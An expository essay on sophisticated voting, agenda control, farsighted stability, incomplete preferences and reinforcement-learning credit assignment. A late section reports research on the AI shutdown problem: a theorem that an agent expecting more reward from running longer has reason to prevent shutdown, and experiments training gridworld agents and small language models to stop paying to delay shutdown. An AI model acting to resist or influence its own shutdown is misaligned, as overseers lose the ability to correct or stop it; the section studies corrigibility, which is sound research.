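A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a two-way vote. If one exists, sophisticated voters choose it under any binary agenda, provided their number is odd and none of them is indifferent between two options. To prove this, work backwards from the last vote. The Condorcet winner wins any last vote in which it appears, so one branch of the vote before leads to it. A majority prefers it to any other option the second branch could lead to, so they vote for the branch that leads to it. The same reasoning applies at every earlier vote.

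This guarantee depends on the two-way format. *Paradoxes in Sequential Voting* (2018) studies plurality and approval elections in which voters cast their ballots one after another, knowing everyone's preferences. The procedure works perfectly with two alternatives, but four are enough for strategic voting to reject a Condorcet winner, or even to elect an option that would lose to every other one.

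When there is no Condorcet winner, the result depends on the agenda. In our three-voter committee, each order of voting gives a different winner, and the winner also depends on whether the voters are sincere or sophisticated.

| First vote | Joins in the second vote | Sincere winner | Sophisticated winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | c | c | b |
| a against c | b | b | a |
| b against c | a | a | c |

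Coming last is an advantage when voters are sincere, because the last option only has to win one vote. When voters are sophisticated, the last option on an amendment agenda wins only if it beats every other option, and moving an option earlier never hurts it. A chair who wants a to win should therefore introduce a last if members vote sincerely and b last if they are sophisticated. If she mistakes sophisticated voters for sincere ones and introduces a last, c wins, which is the worst outcome for a chair with voter 1's preferences.

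The extent of this power depends on the type of agenda. Across agendas in general, sophisticated voting always selects an option from the top cycle, the set of options that beat every other option either directly or through a chain of victories. Every option in the top cycle wins under some agenda.

The top cycle can include a poor choice. Suppose someone adds an option d, a worse version of b that every voter ranks immediately below b. Voter 1 now ranks a, b, d, c, voter 2 ranks b, d, c, a, and voter 3 ranks c, a, b, d. The committee uses a successive agenda, a form common in Europe and Latin America. It considers the options one at a time, in the order d, c, a, b, and either adopts each one, which ends the process, or drops it for good.

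If the committee drops d and c, it will choose a over b. The second ballot is therefore a choice between c and a, and c wins. The first ballot is then a choice between d and c. Voters 1 and 2 prefer d, so the committee adopts d at once. All three members would rather have b, even though each of them forecast the later votes correctly and voted in her own interest.

An amendment agenda can't produce this result. In 1985, Jeffrey Banks described the set of options that sophisticated voters can reach with amendment agendas. An option belongs to the Banks set if it heads a chain in which every member beats all the later ones, and no option outside the chain beats everything in it. No chain headed by d qualifies, because b beats d and everything d beats. More generally, an option that everyone likes less than some alternative is never in the Banks set. With d added, the set consists of a, b and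 c.

Shepsle and Weingast had published a quick way to find the winner of an amendment agenda a year earlier. We list the options in agenda order and work backwards from the last one, which stays. We keep each earlier option if it beats every entry now in the later places, and otherwise we replace it with the entry just after it. The entry in first place at the end wins. For the order a, b, c, we keep c, and we keep b because it beats c. But a loses to c, so b takes its place and wins. For the order d, c, a, b, the same method gives a.

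Shepsle and Weingast also considered a chair who must put a given option first but can decide what follows it. She can get any option that beats the first one, or that beats another option that beats it. If a has to come first, she can still get b, even though b would lose to a in a single vote. She does this by adding c at the end, as at the start of our example.

Foresight can also change the outcome when members remove options one by one. *Sequential Elimination Voting Games* (2022) studies voters who take turns striking out a candidate. Suppose the first voter ranks a, b, c and the second ranks b, a, c. If both are sincere, the first strikes out c and the second strikes out a, leaving b. A strategic first voter strikes out b instead, because she knows the second will then strike out c, leaving a. The paper proves that strategic voters always reach the result that sincere voters would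 reach if they took their turns in reverse order. If only some voters are strategic, one can find the result by letting the sincere voters take their turns first and then the strategic ones in reverse order.

### When voters know less

To use backward induction, voter 1 has to know the complete agenda and be sure that the chair won't add to it. She also has to know how the other two voters rank the options, and expect them to act on those rankings in the final vote. If there are ties, backward induction may not predict a single outcome for the final vote.

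Suppose voter 1 knows the agenda but isn't sure what the others prefer. She values a at 10, b at 6 and c at 0. She is certain that b would beat c and thinks that a would beat c with probability p. Her first vote matters only if the other two disagree, so p should be her estimate for that case. Voting for a is then worth 10p, and voting for b is worth 6. She should vote for b if p is below 0.6. If p is above 0.6, she should vote for a, so the sincere vote is also the farsighted one. Her choice now depends on how much she prefers a to b, as well as on her ranking.

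For some agendas, voters don't need to guess. Suppose the options are low, medium and high funding for a project, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from her favourite. Voter L prefers low, then medium, then high. Voter M prefers medium, then high, then low. Voter H prefers high, then medium, then low. If the first vote is on whether to adopt high funding, only H votes for it. In the second vote, M and H choose medium over low. Each voter votes for the side that contains her favourite among the remaining options, and none could gain by voting differently.

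The first vote could instead be on whether to adopt medium funding. M votes yes and H votes no. If L also votes no, hoping for low funding, medium fails and she will lose the final vote between low and high. She should vote for medium, but she needs to know what the others prefer to see that.

The difference is that the first agenda divides the options into neighbouring groups, while the second puts low and high together. If every vote separates neighbouring groups and preferences have a single peak, voting for the side with one's favourite is an equilibrium, and the Condorcet winner is chosen even if voters know nothing about each other. This is a practical reason to vote on extreme proposals before moderate ones. Doing so doesn't help our first committee, whose preferences form a majority cycle. Single-peaked preferences can't produce a cycle when the number of voters is odd, so no ordering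 of a, b and c gives all three voters a single peak.

Sincere and sophisticated voters can also reach the same decisions while casting different votes. In the model of *Voting with Random Proposers* (2024), a randomly chosen member proposes an alternative to the current policy in each round. If members propose what is best for them, both kinds of voting give the same winner in every round, but the members who vote for it may differ. An observer who saw only the committee's decisions could not tell how far ahead its members were thinking.

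Sincere voting has a stronger defence when the committee has to produce a complete ranking. In *Agenda-manipulation in ranking* (2020), a chair decides which pairs to put to a vote, and the results determine the order of all the options. Whatever the chair and the other voters do, no other strategy produces an obviously better ranking than sincere voting, and every other strategy produces an obviously worse one in some cases. A ranking is "obviously better" than another if it agrees more closely with the voter's own. Voter 1 lost nothing by voting for b over a when only the overall winner counted, but when the whole ranking counts, that vote helps to put b above a.

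### Experiments with people

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether people vote in a sophisticated way. If our committee is sophisticated, voter 1 votes for b in both ballots, but a sincere voter whose favourite was b would have done the same. An observer can call voter 1 sophisticated only if they know that she prefers a, which isn't in the voting record. The problem is especially serious for legislators, who may also vote for an amendment because their constituents expect it.

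In an experiment, the researcher can set participants' preferences by paying each of them a different amount for each possible group decision. Economists call these induced preferences. If a participant would earn the most from alternative a but votes against it, the vote is good evidence that she was looking ahead, as long as she understood the rules.

The experiments on agendas grew out of a flying club's choice of a new fleet of aircraft. According to *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), early discussions had reduced hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, but members still held strong and conflicting views. The club was to decide by majority vote at a single meeting, and two members, Charles Plott and Michael Levine, had a chance to shape the agenda.

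The votes in Plott and Levine's study were between sets of options, which makes even short-sighted voting ambiguous. One person may vote for the set that contains her favourite, while another avoids the set that contains what she likes least. Their model therefore treats each individual as choosing at random among several decision rules. After running experiments, they concluded that the club's decision could not be dismissed as an accident. An agenda can evidently steer a group even if its writer doesn't know exactly how each member will decide.

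A follow-up chapter, *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978), is more careful about how far this generalizes. It states that agendas clearly matter when the experiment's rules severely restrict conversation among committee members, but that nobody had yet established the full range of conditions under which they matter. Conversation could matter a good deal in our example because it would let voter 1 find out what the others prefer and let voter 3 offer her deal, although she would still have to persuade voter 1 to trust her.

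Herzberg and Wilson (1988), in *Results on Sophisticated Voting in an Experimental Setting*, tested foresight more directly. They noted that many formal theories assume decision makers, from legislators to school board members, vote sophisticatedly, despite little evidence that they do. Their series of laboratory experiments, which used a simplified agenda, contradicted the general claim that sophisticated voting is everywhere. The experiments leave open how often legislators vote this way, because legislators have more practice and more at stake than laboratory participants but also face longer agendas and less certain information.

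Practice seems to help people vote strategically. In *Strategic Voting in Agenda-Controlled Committee Experiments*, Eckel and Holt (1989) had committees vote on a fixed agenda of two-way decisions. An agenda setter could control the final decision only by knowing whether members voted myopically or strategically. Participants voted myopically at first, but strategic voting became more common as they gained experience.

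Eckel and Holt also compared two things that might encourage strategic voting. They either gave members the same induced preferences in successive meetings or publicly announced how many voters had each type. Repeating the preferences was more likely to lead to strategic voting. This is a little surprising, since the announcement gives voters much of the information that backward induction requires. One explanation is that people don't readily work out the consequences of a first vote from a description, but notice them after losing the second vote a few times. People who learn this way, like artificial voters trained by trial and error, may end up casting the sophisticated vote without ever solving the game backwards.

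For the same reason, these results are weaker evidence about decisions that come up only once. A committee that votes on a new fleet or a major bill doesn't get several attempts with the same preferences. If the experiments are a good guide, a killer amendment should work best at a first meeting.

Some groups can discuss what went wrong instead of learning from repetition alone. *Agendas and Strategic Voting* (Holt and Anderson, 1999) describes a classroom exercise in which students decide by majority vote which public projects to fund. Different agendas lead the class to vote in a cycle and to spend too much. In the discussion afterwards, students can discover how agenda design and strategic voting change the outcome. As a teaching exercise, it offers little evidence about how common foresight is, but it suggests that the idea is easy to grasp once people have seen the problem.

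*Reaching Consensus Under a Deadline* (Bannikova, Dery and colleagues, 2020) studies a different kind of voting but still treats short-sightedness as the realistic assumption. A group has to agree on a candidate before time runs out. Everyone first votes for her favourite. Then one voter at a time may change her ballot, and the group sees the new totals. If no candidate reaches the required majority by the deadline, everyone gets the outcome she likes least.

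Bannikova and colleagues assume that voters consider only how a new ballot would change which candidates can still win. They justify this with earlier experiments in which most people could follow only a few steps of reasoning about what others think, and with an analysis that classed a large proportion of people as myopic. They also had people play the game online and compared them with rational voting programs. The programs reached agreement more often and left voters more satisfied overall, so the researchers suggest that letting programs vote on people's behalf may often be best. Since the voters in their model are also myopic, people may do worse in such games for reasons other than a lack of foresight.

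### Farsightedness without an agenda

A binary agenda has a last vote, so a voter can reason backwards from it. Many other situations have no fixed end. Countries can join and leave alliances, and a majority can reopen a question that an earlier majority settled.

In traditional theories, an outcome is stable if no group could replace it with one that all the group's members prefer. In 1974, the economist John Harsanyi objected that this test is short-sighted, because the new outcome may be replaced too, so a group should care about where the chain of replacements ends. In 1994, Michael Chwe developed this idea into a general theory of farsighted stability.

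The central definition is indirect dominance. An outcome y indirectly dominates x if a chain of moves leads from x to y and, at each step, some group can make the next move and all its members prefer y to the outcome they are leaving. Each group's members compare their current outcome with y and ignore what they get in between.

Suppose Ann can change x to y, and Ben can then change y to z, which he prefers. Ann gets 2 from x, 1 from y and 3 from z. A myopic Ann stays at x because y gives her less. A farsighted Ann moves to y because she expects Ben to go on to z. If we swap Ann's payoffs from y and z, the myopic Ann moves to y and ends up with 1 when Ben goes on to z, while the farsighted Ann stays at x and keeps 2.

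Suppose the three-voter committee has no agenda, and any two members can replace the present outcome with any other at any time. No outcome is then stable by the short-sighted test, because voters 2 and 3 prefer c to a, voters 1 and 2 prefer b to c, and voters 1 and 3 prefer a to b.

An outcome passes Chwe's test if every possible move away from it could lead to another stable outcome that at least one member of the moving group does not prefer to the original. For example, voters 2 and 3 could replace outcome a with c, but voters 1 and 2 could then replace c with b. Voter 3 prefers a to b, so she has a reason not to join the first move. No other pair would want to replace a. The committee's preferences are symmetrical, so the same argument applies to b and c, and all three outcomes are farsightedly stable.

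The test now rules out no outcomes, whereas before it ruled out all of them. Chwe designed it to be cautious, so it rejects an outcome only if some group could move away from it without any such risk. Voter 3 is deterred because the committee might go on to b, though the theory doesn't make this certain. A fixed agenda removes the uncertainty. If c is the last option to enter, she knows that a would lead to c and that b would be final, and this determines the committee's decision.

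## Agents with incomplete preferences, treated as committees

A tenant can't decide between A, a small flat near her work, and B, a larger one out of town. Then the owner of the small flat cuts the rent by $10 a month. She prefers this cheaper version, A+, to A, but she still can't decide between A+ and B. Her preferences are incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of options she neither prefers one nor regards them as equally good.

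If she were merely indifferent between A and B, any saving on A would make her prefer it to B, but the $10 saving doesn't. A lack of preference that persists when one option is slightly improved is called a preferential gap. A utility function, which ranks options by giving each one a number, can't represent such a gap. It would have to give B the same number as both A and A+, while giving A+ a higher number than A.

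One way to picture such an agent is as a committee that acts only when its members agree. Two members are enough here.

| Member | Likes best | Second | Least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | A+ | A |
| 2 | A+ | A | B |

Both members prefer A+ to A, so the committee does too. They disagree about whether B is better than either version of the small flat, so the committee has no preference between B and either version. The majority committees of the previous section could compare any two options, but their preferences could form a cycle. A committee that requires unanimity has no preference between two options if even one member dissents, but its preferences can't form a cycle, because if every member prefers x to y and y to z, every member prefers x to z.

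The committee is only a description, and nothing inside the agent has to correspond to its members. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) relies on a theorem by Richard Bradley that makes this description precise for a broad class of agents. Each member is a pair of functions, one for probability and one for desirability, so members can disagree about facts as well as values. Petersen keeps to the simpler case in which all members share the same beliefs.

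### Two short-sighted rules

Suppose the agent holds A+ and can swap it for B, then swap B for A. A permissive agent accepts any swap for something it doesn't rank lower. It doesn't rank B below A+ or A below B, so it makes both swaps and ends up with A when it could have kept A+.

Suppose the agent holds A and can swap it for B, and can then swap B for A+. A vetoing agent makes a swap only if it prefers the new option, so any member who dislikes the swap can block it. Member 2 likes B least and blocks the first swap. The agent keeps A, although making both swaps would have given it A+, which both members prefer to A.

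| Rule | A+ for B, then B for A | A for B, then B for A+ |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Ends with A | Ends with A+ |
| Vetoing | Keeps A+ | Keeps A |

Each rule gets one of the two problems right, but only by luck, since neither looks past the current offer.

The permissive agent's preferences would have allowed it to stop at any point, whereas Alex had to keep trading computers in a circle because he preferred each new one to the last. Petersen therefore separates two standards. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss. It is opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences would permit that. Every opportunistic agent is unexploitable, but the permissive agent is unexploitable without being opportunistic.

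### Would the members sign a contract?

The AI safety researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that a vetoing committee has a reason to remove the gaps in its preferences. Suppose a coin toss gives the committee either A, which it can swap for B, or B, which it can swap for A+. Member 2 blocks the first swap and member 1 blocks the second, so the committee ends up with A or B, each half the time.

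Before the toss, the members could agree to give up these two vetoes. The committee would then get B half the time and A+ half the time. B would be as likely as before, and all the probability of A would move to A+. Both members prefer A+ to A, so both expect to gain.

A contract can also work when the offers are less evenly balanced. If the committee starts with A only a third of the time and B otherwise, it can always swap A for B but swap B for A+ only half the time. It then gets B two thirds of the time, as it would without the contract, and A+ instead of A the other third. Wentworth and Lorell argue that some contract of this kind, random if necessary, exists whenever an agent has a gap like the one between A, A+ and B. Once the members have signed, the committee acts on preferences that a utility function can represent. In the evenly balanced case, it ranks A+ above B and B above A.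 On this view, incomplete preferences are unstable because the agent would want to complete them.

The contract has to be binding, because if the toss gives the committee B, member 1 would like her veto back, just as voter 3 in the previous section would have liked to break her promise. The members must also be farsighted when they sign and myopic when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this odd combination, and suggest that it fits cases where the planning happens outside the agent. A designer, evolution or a training process might set the preferences in advance for an agent that then trades myopically.

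The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that the argument covers only the vetoing rule. An agent can instead compare whole sequences of swaps. It rules out a sequence if another has a result that is better for some member and worse for none, and picks freely among the rest. If it starts with A and can reach A+ through B, it rules out keeping A and makes the first swap. It needs no contract, because it already collects the gain. An agent that can't see that A+ is available misses the gain, but it also has no reason to change its preferences. Thornley accepts that a farsighted designer could gain by completing a myopic agent's preferences, but points out that the designer may also have reasons to leave them incomplete.

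Wentworth replied that real agents seldom know which offers will come. An agent that swaps A for B may or may not get the chance to swap B for A+, so it has to compare A with a gamble. Thornley thinks his rule extends to gambles, but it is then less clear which choices are wasteful. Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, discuss two principles that give different answers about such choices. Stochastic Dominance requires an agent to prefer one gamble to another if the first gives preferred outcomes with the same probabilities. Statewise Maximality lets an agent decline to rank one gamble below another if the first is certain not to produce an outcome the agent likes less than the other's.

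Without the contract, a fair coin toss gives the committee A or B. With the contract, it gives B or A+. Stochastic Dominance compares the probabilities of these outcomes and requires the committee to prefer the contract. Statewise Maximality compares what the committee gets with and without the contract for each result of the toss. On one result the contract replaces A with B, and on the other it replaces B with A+. The committee has no preference in either case, so Statewise Maximality permits it to decline the contract. Whether a committee wastes anything by keeping its vetoes therefore depends on which principle is right.

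### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Petersen's own proposal, Dynamic Strong Maximality, is a more exact rule for choosing among plans. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It lists the plans it can still carry out.
2. It strikes out every plan that is worse than another plan on the list.
3. It strikes out every plan it considers exactly as good as one it has already struck out, and repeats this until nothing more goes.
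4. If some of the remaining plans were acceptable at an earlier step and others weren't, it strikes out those that weren't.
5. It picks any plan that is left and takes its first step.

Steps 2 and 3 are a rule called Strong Maximality, which Bradley (2015) proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. Step 3 makes no difference if preferences are transitive, but Bradley requires a rational agent's preferences only to be Suzumura consistent. This means that no cycle of "at least as good as" judgements contains a strict preference. He shows that Strong Maximality always leaves at least one option if and only if preferences meet this condition.

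Step 4 is Petersen's addition, and it protects the agent that starts with A+. This agent's plans lead to A+, B or A. It strikes out A, which is worse than A+, and may choose either of the others. Suppose it swaps A+ for B and must then choose between B and A. Neither is worse than the other, but A was struck out at the start, so it keeps B. If the agent starts with A instead, it strikes out A, makes the first swap, and may then keep B or go on to A+. It never ends up with A in either problem.

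Abraham's problem from the first section has the same structure. Turning back at the foot of the mountain is worse than never having left, and sacrificing Isaac can't be compared with either. Before he sets out, the rule lets Abraham stay at home or go through with the sacrifice. Once he has set out, it requires the sacrifice. This keeps him from ending up with an outcome worse than one he could have had, but only by letting an arbitrary earlier choice determine a terrible one. Someone who arrived at the same mountain without having chosen to go there would be free to turn back.

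Petersen combines these rules with each of the ways of choosing defined earlier for agents whose preferences change.

| Way of choosing | Never forced into a sure loss | Never misses a sure gain | Where the result holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, with Strong Maximality | Yes | No | When the agent faces no uncertainty |
| Naive, with the dynamic rule | Yes | Yes | Also under uncertainty, if chances don't depend on later plans |
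| Sophisticated, with the dynamic rule | Yes | Yes | Also when chances depend on later plans |
| Resolute | Yes | Yes | With or without uncertainty |

The myopic result does not require foresight, because a forced loss would require a cycle of swaps that includes a strict preference, and Suzumura consistency rules out such cycles. But the agent can still take a loss without being forced to, as the permissive agent does.

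A naive agent usually gets into trouble because it later abandons its plan. Under Petersen's rule, a plan is acceptable later exactly when it was acceptable before, so this doesn't happen. The proof assumes that the agent's preferences are stable and that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. The toxin puzzle violates the second assumption, because the chance of being paid depends on whether the agent will later drink.

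Sophisticated choice doesn't need the condition about probabilities, but when preferences are incomplete, a later choice may have no single best option for backward induction to use. Petersen therefore uses a procedure from Wlodek Rabinowicz, which splits the problem into one version for each option the agent might pick, solves each version and then compares the solutions. Backward induction still compares options only locally, so it leaves out what the agent gave up earlier. Strong Maximality alone therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent takes every sure gain, but adding step 4 does.

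A resolute agent never carries out a plan that looked worse than another at the start, so Petersen doesn't need a separate proof for this case. Together, these results refute the claim that incomplete preferences by themselves lead to sure losses, but they don't show that an agent with such preferences will follow one of the safe rules.

### Does the agent complete its preferences anyway?

Someone who watches the agent swap A+ for B and then refuse A might conclude that it prefers B to A. If the agent makes enough choices like this, it might come to act as though its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this the trammelling concern.

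His first answer, in a part he wrote with Eric Chen, depends on the difference between what an agent may do and what it does. If a mule can't compare hay with water, it may walk to either. Once it is walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will stop, but that doesn't mean it had to choose hay. In the same way, the agent with B refuses A because it is carrying out a plan, but at the start it could equally have chosen a plan that kept A+.

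Wentworth objected that this only moves the completion to the first step. The agent picks a plan at the beginning and from then on acts as an agent with complete preferences would. A designer who wants an agent that never spends resources to move between two kinds of outcome gains little from knowing that the agent might have chosen a different plan. Other critics pointed to the agent that starts with A and can reach A+ through B. Under Petersen's rule, the agent must swap A for B, although it ranks neither above the other. A preferential gap between two options therefore doesn't stop an agent from trading one for the other when the trade leads to something better than what it started with.

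Petersen replied that no complete ranking predicts all of the agent's choices. If the agent may pick either A+ or B, a complete ranking could match this only by treating them as equal. That ranking would then have to place B+, a slightly better version of B, above A+, and so predict that the agent always picks B+ over A+. An agent with a gap in its preferences may still pick A+.

Both sides can be right about the same agent. The gap in its preferences shows up when we compare its choices across many separate problems, but not while it carries out a single plan. The objection is therefore strongest for an agent that treats all the decisions it will ever make as one decision tree, because it chooses a plan only once.

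The argument about plans doesn't apply when the agent doesn't foresee part of the tree. Suppose it believes it is making a final choice between A+ and B, picks B, and then discovers that it could swap B for A. Because it turned down A+, which is better than A, an extended version of Petersen's rule requires it to keep B. The agent now reliably chooses B over A, though it didn't compare them in advance, and Petersen accepts that this is a real case of trammelling.

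He proves that trammelling is limited. If the unforeseen part of the tree contains no new outcomes, there is no trammelling. If it does, the limit depends on how many groups the outcomes fall into, where the agent can compare any two outcomes in the same group but none from different groups. The agent's choice stays open between at least as many outcomes as there are groups, because the best outcome in each group is never worse than any other outcome. In our example the groups are {A, A+} and {B}, so the choice between A+ and B stays open however many other choices the agent faces. The proof assumes transitive preferences and a tree without chance events. It guarantees lasting gaps only between the best outcomes of different groups, so with two groups of a thousand outcomes each, it guarantees just one.

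### Training an agent to choose at random

An agent that expects to achieve more by running longer has a reason to prevent people from shutting it down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out Thornley's theorem to this effect, which assumes, among other things, that the agent reasons by backward induction and doesn't mind tampering with the shutdown button. As a remedy, Thornley proposes giving the agent incomplete preferences. It would have preferences between courses of events that last equally long, but none between courses of different lengths.

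In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) tried to train this pattern into simple agents. They define preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. This definition lets a trainer reward a lack of preference.

Their agents move around small grids and collect coins. In the main grid, a run lasts four steps, or eight if the agent steps on a button that delays shutdown. The best available coin is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. The trainers group runs into series, and the reward for collecting a coin of value c is

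λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here i is the current run's position in the series, N is the number of times the agent has already chosen a run of this length, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most it could have collected in a run of this length. The constant λ is between 0 and 1, and the experiments used 0.9. If the agent had chosen all lengths equally often, it would have chosen each one (i − 1)/k times so far, so it earns less for a length it has chosen more often than that and more for one it has chosen less often.

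Two runs are enough to see why this favours random choice. Suppose the agent always collects the best coin, so that c/m is 1. The reward is then 1 for the first run. For the second, it is about 0.95 if the agent chooses the same length again and 1.05 if it chooses the other. Alternating would earn the most, but the agent can't tell which run it is in. If it always chooses the same length, it earns 1.95. If it chooses each length with equal probability, it earns 2.00 on average, the most any available policy can achieve. Thornley and colleagues prove more generally that, in any series of more than one run, every policy with the highest expected return chooses all lengths equally often and collects as much as possible within each.

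Ten agents trained with this reward, and ten with an ordinary reward equal to the value of each coin collected. Each agent played 131,072 runs. "Neutrality" measures how random the choice of length is, and with two lengths it ranges from 0 to 1. "Usefulness" is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen.

| Reward | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
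| Ordinary | 0.199 | 0.936 |
| Penalises repeated lengths | 0.995 | 0.900 |

A neutrality of 0.199 corresponds to choosing one length about 97% of the time, and 0.995 corresponds to a split of about 54 to 46. The ordinary agents nearly always pressed the button. The others pressed it about half the time and became useful about as quickly.

Usefulness, however, doesn't measure what an agent loses by choosing a short run. If we ignore discounting, an ideal neutral agent in this grid collects 2.5 on average, and one that always presses the button collects 3. If the coin in the long run were worth 100, the averages would be 51 and 100. This is Thorstad's main objection. He compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that he will be better off not paying his taxes whether or not he goes to jail, and overlooks that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley and colleagues accept the loss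 because an agent that reliably picks the long run has the preference they want to avoid.

Dividing by m requires the trainer to know how much the agent could have collected, which is unrealistic for complicated tasks. Thornley and colleagues also tested training without the division, varying the value of one coin from 0.01 to 100 while keeping the other at 1. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as the values differed by no more than a factor of ten. This threshold is fairly loose, since an agent that chooses one length 89% of the time still reaches it.

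These experiments show that reward can train agents to choose randomly between lengths while having firm preferences within each length. They are weaker evidence of a preferential gap. We could tell that the tenant had a gap because improving one flat did not settle her choice, whereas the trainers trained new agents each time they changed the coin's value. Both lengths also earn equal reward in the main grid, so an indifferent agent could behave the same way. Over a whole series, the trained policy maximises an ordinary numerical return. It keeps choosing randomly because the trainer rewards random choice, which fits Thornley's point that a farsighted designer may prefer to leave a gap in place.

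Going from coin-collecting to shutdown also requires an argument about gambles. Outside a grid, an agent rarely chooses how long it will run, and can only make one length more likely than another. Thornley and colleagues give an argument, which they describe as somewhat speculative, that an agent that doesn't shift these chances when doing so requires no sacrifice won't make a sacrifice to shift them. Similarly, someone who is content to decide by tossing a coin has no reason to spend money on biasing it.

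Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. They used the same kind of reward to train neural networks in grids and to fine-tune two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then gave the language models an unfamiliar kind of problem, in which a model could pay to influence when it was shut down. Training cut Qwen's average probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. Before training, paying was each model's most likely choice on more than half of the prompts, and afterwards on at most 1%. If the argument about gambles held fully for these models, the probability of paying would have fallen to about zero.

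## What a single learner converges to

A program that learns by reinforcement needs no decision rule in advance. It tries actions, receives rewards and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. The rule it ends up following depends on which rewards count towards each action's score, a matter computer scientists call credit assignment.

### Three ways to assign credit

The simplest method credits an action only with the reward from the same step. The program averages these rewards for each action in each state and picks the action with the highest average. It converges to myopic choice whatever the discount function, because the averages don't include later rewards.

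Policy gradient methods credit an action with the return from the start of the episode, meaning one complete run of the task. The policy contains adjustable numbers, and training nudges them in whichever direction raises the expected return. In practice, the program plays an episode and then makes each action it took more or less likely, depending on a score. For an action taken after n steps, the score is

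d(n)r₁ + d(n+1)r₂ + d(n+2)r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for that action and d is the discount function. Earlier rewards drop out because the action couldn't have affected them. The later rewards keep the weights they had at the start of the episode.

A third family of methods learns continuation values. The program stores an estimate Q(s, a) for every action in every state, and after each step it moves the estimate towards a target. Two standard targets are:

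- SARSA: r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent takes next
- Q-learning: r + γ max over b of Q(s′, b), where b ranges over all the actions available next

Policy iteration, the first section's method of repeatedly switching to the action with the highest Q, does the same job with exact values.

SARSA estimates the value of actions given how the agent actually behaves, including its random exploration, while Q-learning estimates their value if the agent chooses the best action from the next step on. In the earlier two-step example, A gives a reward of 3, and B gives 1 and leads to a choice between 5 and 0. If the 0 becomes −50 and the agent explores by picking at random one time in five, it makes the bad second choice a tenth of the time. SARSA then values B at 1 + 4.5 − 5 = 0.5, so the agent prefers A, whereas Q-learning values B at 6. The two methods agree again once the agent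 stops exploring.

### One optimum under exponential discounting

With exponential discounting, the policy gradient score is γⁿ(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …). This is the return from the present state multiplied by γⁿ, which is the same for every action available there. Programmers often leave γⁿ out, which doesn't change which action scores best. Policy gradient methods, Q-learning and policy iteration therefore all target the same optimal policy, as does SARSA if exploration fades away. This is the learner's version of Skalse and Abate's theorem that resolute, naive and sophisticated choice coincide under exponential discounting.

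Q-learning with a complete table of state-action values converges to the optimal values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and shrinks its adjustments at a suitable rate. Policy gradient methods follow the local slope of expected return, so they can stall at a suboptimal policy that no small change improves.

Neural networks replace the table when there are too many states to list, but a network can express only some policies. Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier showed in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* that Q-learning doesn't account for this limit when it picks the best next action. If a network can't tell two rooms apart, the agent has to turn the same way in both, yet Q-learning may value the first room as though the agent could turn left there and right in the second. They found that such inconsistent choices can make the value estimates too high or too low,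 and can even prevent them from settling.

### The gym problem as a training problem

In the gym example, buying a membership gives a reward of -1, exercising gives -16 immediately and 30 one step later, and the three steps have weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Once the agent has a membership, each method gives the choice to exercise a different score.

| What training credits to exercising | Score | Score for going home |
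|---|---|---|
| Reward of this step | −16 | 0 |
| Later rewards, with their weights from the start | −8 + 10 = 2 | 0 |
| Later rewards, with weights that restart here | −16 + 15 = −1 | 0 |

Let p be the probability that the agent exercises after buying. Under the weights from the start, buying is worth −1 + 2p. A policy gradient learner that sometimes buys gets a score of 2 whenever it then exercises, so p rises. Once p is above 1/2, buying is worth more than going home, so training favours buying too. The learner ends up behaving resolutely, buying and then exercising, without having made a plan or resolved to keep one.

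The learner's starting point can greatly delay convergence. Suppose the policy stores one number for each of the two choices, converts it to a probability with the logistic function, and follows the exact slope of the expected return. If it starts by buying half the time and exercising after a tenth of those purchases, buying loses money at first. The probability of buying drops to about 7% before the probability of exercising reaches 1/2, and then recovers. If it instead starts by exercising after one purchase in a hundred, the probability of buying falls below 1 in 10²⁰. Following the exact slope still leads to buying and exercising eventually, but a program that learns from actual episodes would never buy another membership.

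If the weights restart at each choice, exercising scores −1 and p falls towards 0. Buying is then worth −1, so the learner stops buying too and goes home at once. This behaviour is sophisticated in that the agent acts as if it had foreseen its own reluctance, though it has only learned from memberships it didn't use. Partway through training, the agent can look naive. If p starts at 0.9, buying is worth 0.8 by the weights from the start, so the agent at first buys more often even as it exercises less, and it gives up buying only after p has dropped below 1/2.

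Both learners can train on the same episodes with the same rewards. They differ only in whether discounting restarts at each choice, which has no effect under exponential discounting.

We can get naive behaviour from a program that learns what each action leads to and works out the best plan afresh at every step. It buys the gym membership and then goes home. More practice doesn't help, because its knowledge of the gym is already correct. It is wrong about its own later choices, and nothing in its training corrects that error.

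### Learning with a deadline

People can learn about their later choices by watching themselves. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (Hu and Zhou, 2024) turns this idea into a procedure. An agent watches a quantity go up or down by one unit at random each period and decides when to stop, by period T at the latest, like a gambler deciding when to leave a casino. At first she is naive. After each round she observes what she did at every point, assumes she will do the same again, and picks the best action at each point on that assumption.

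Hu and Zhou prove that a single learner chooses exactly like a sophisticated agent after at most T − 1 rounds. Her last real decision is correct from the start because no later choice can upset it. One round of training corrects the decision before it, the next round corrects the one before that, and so on.

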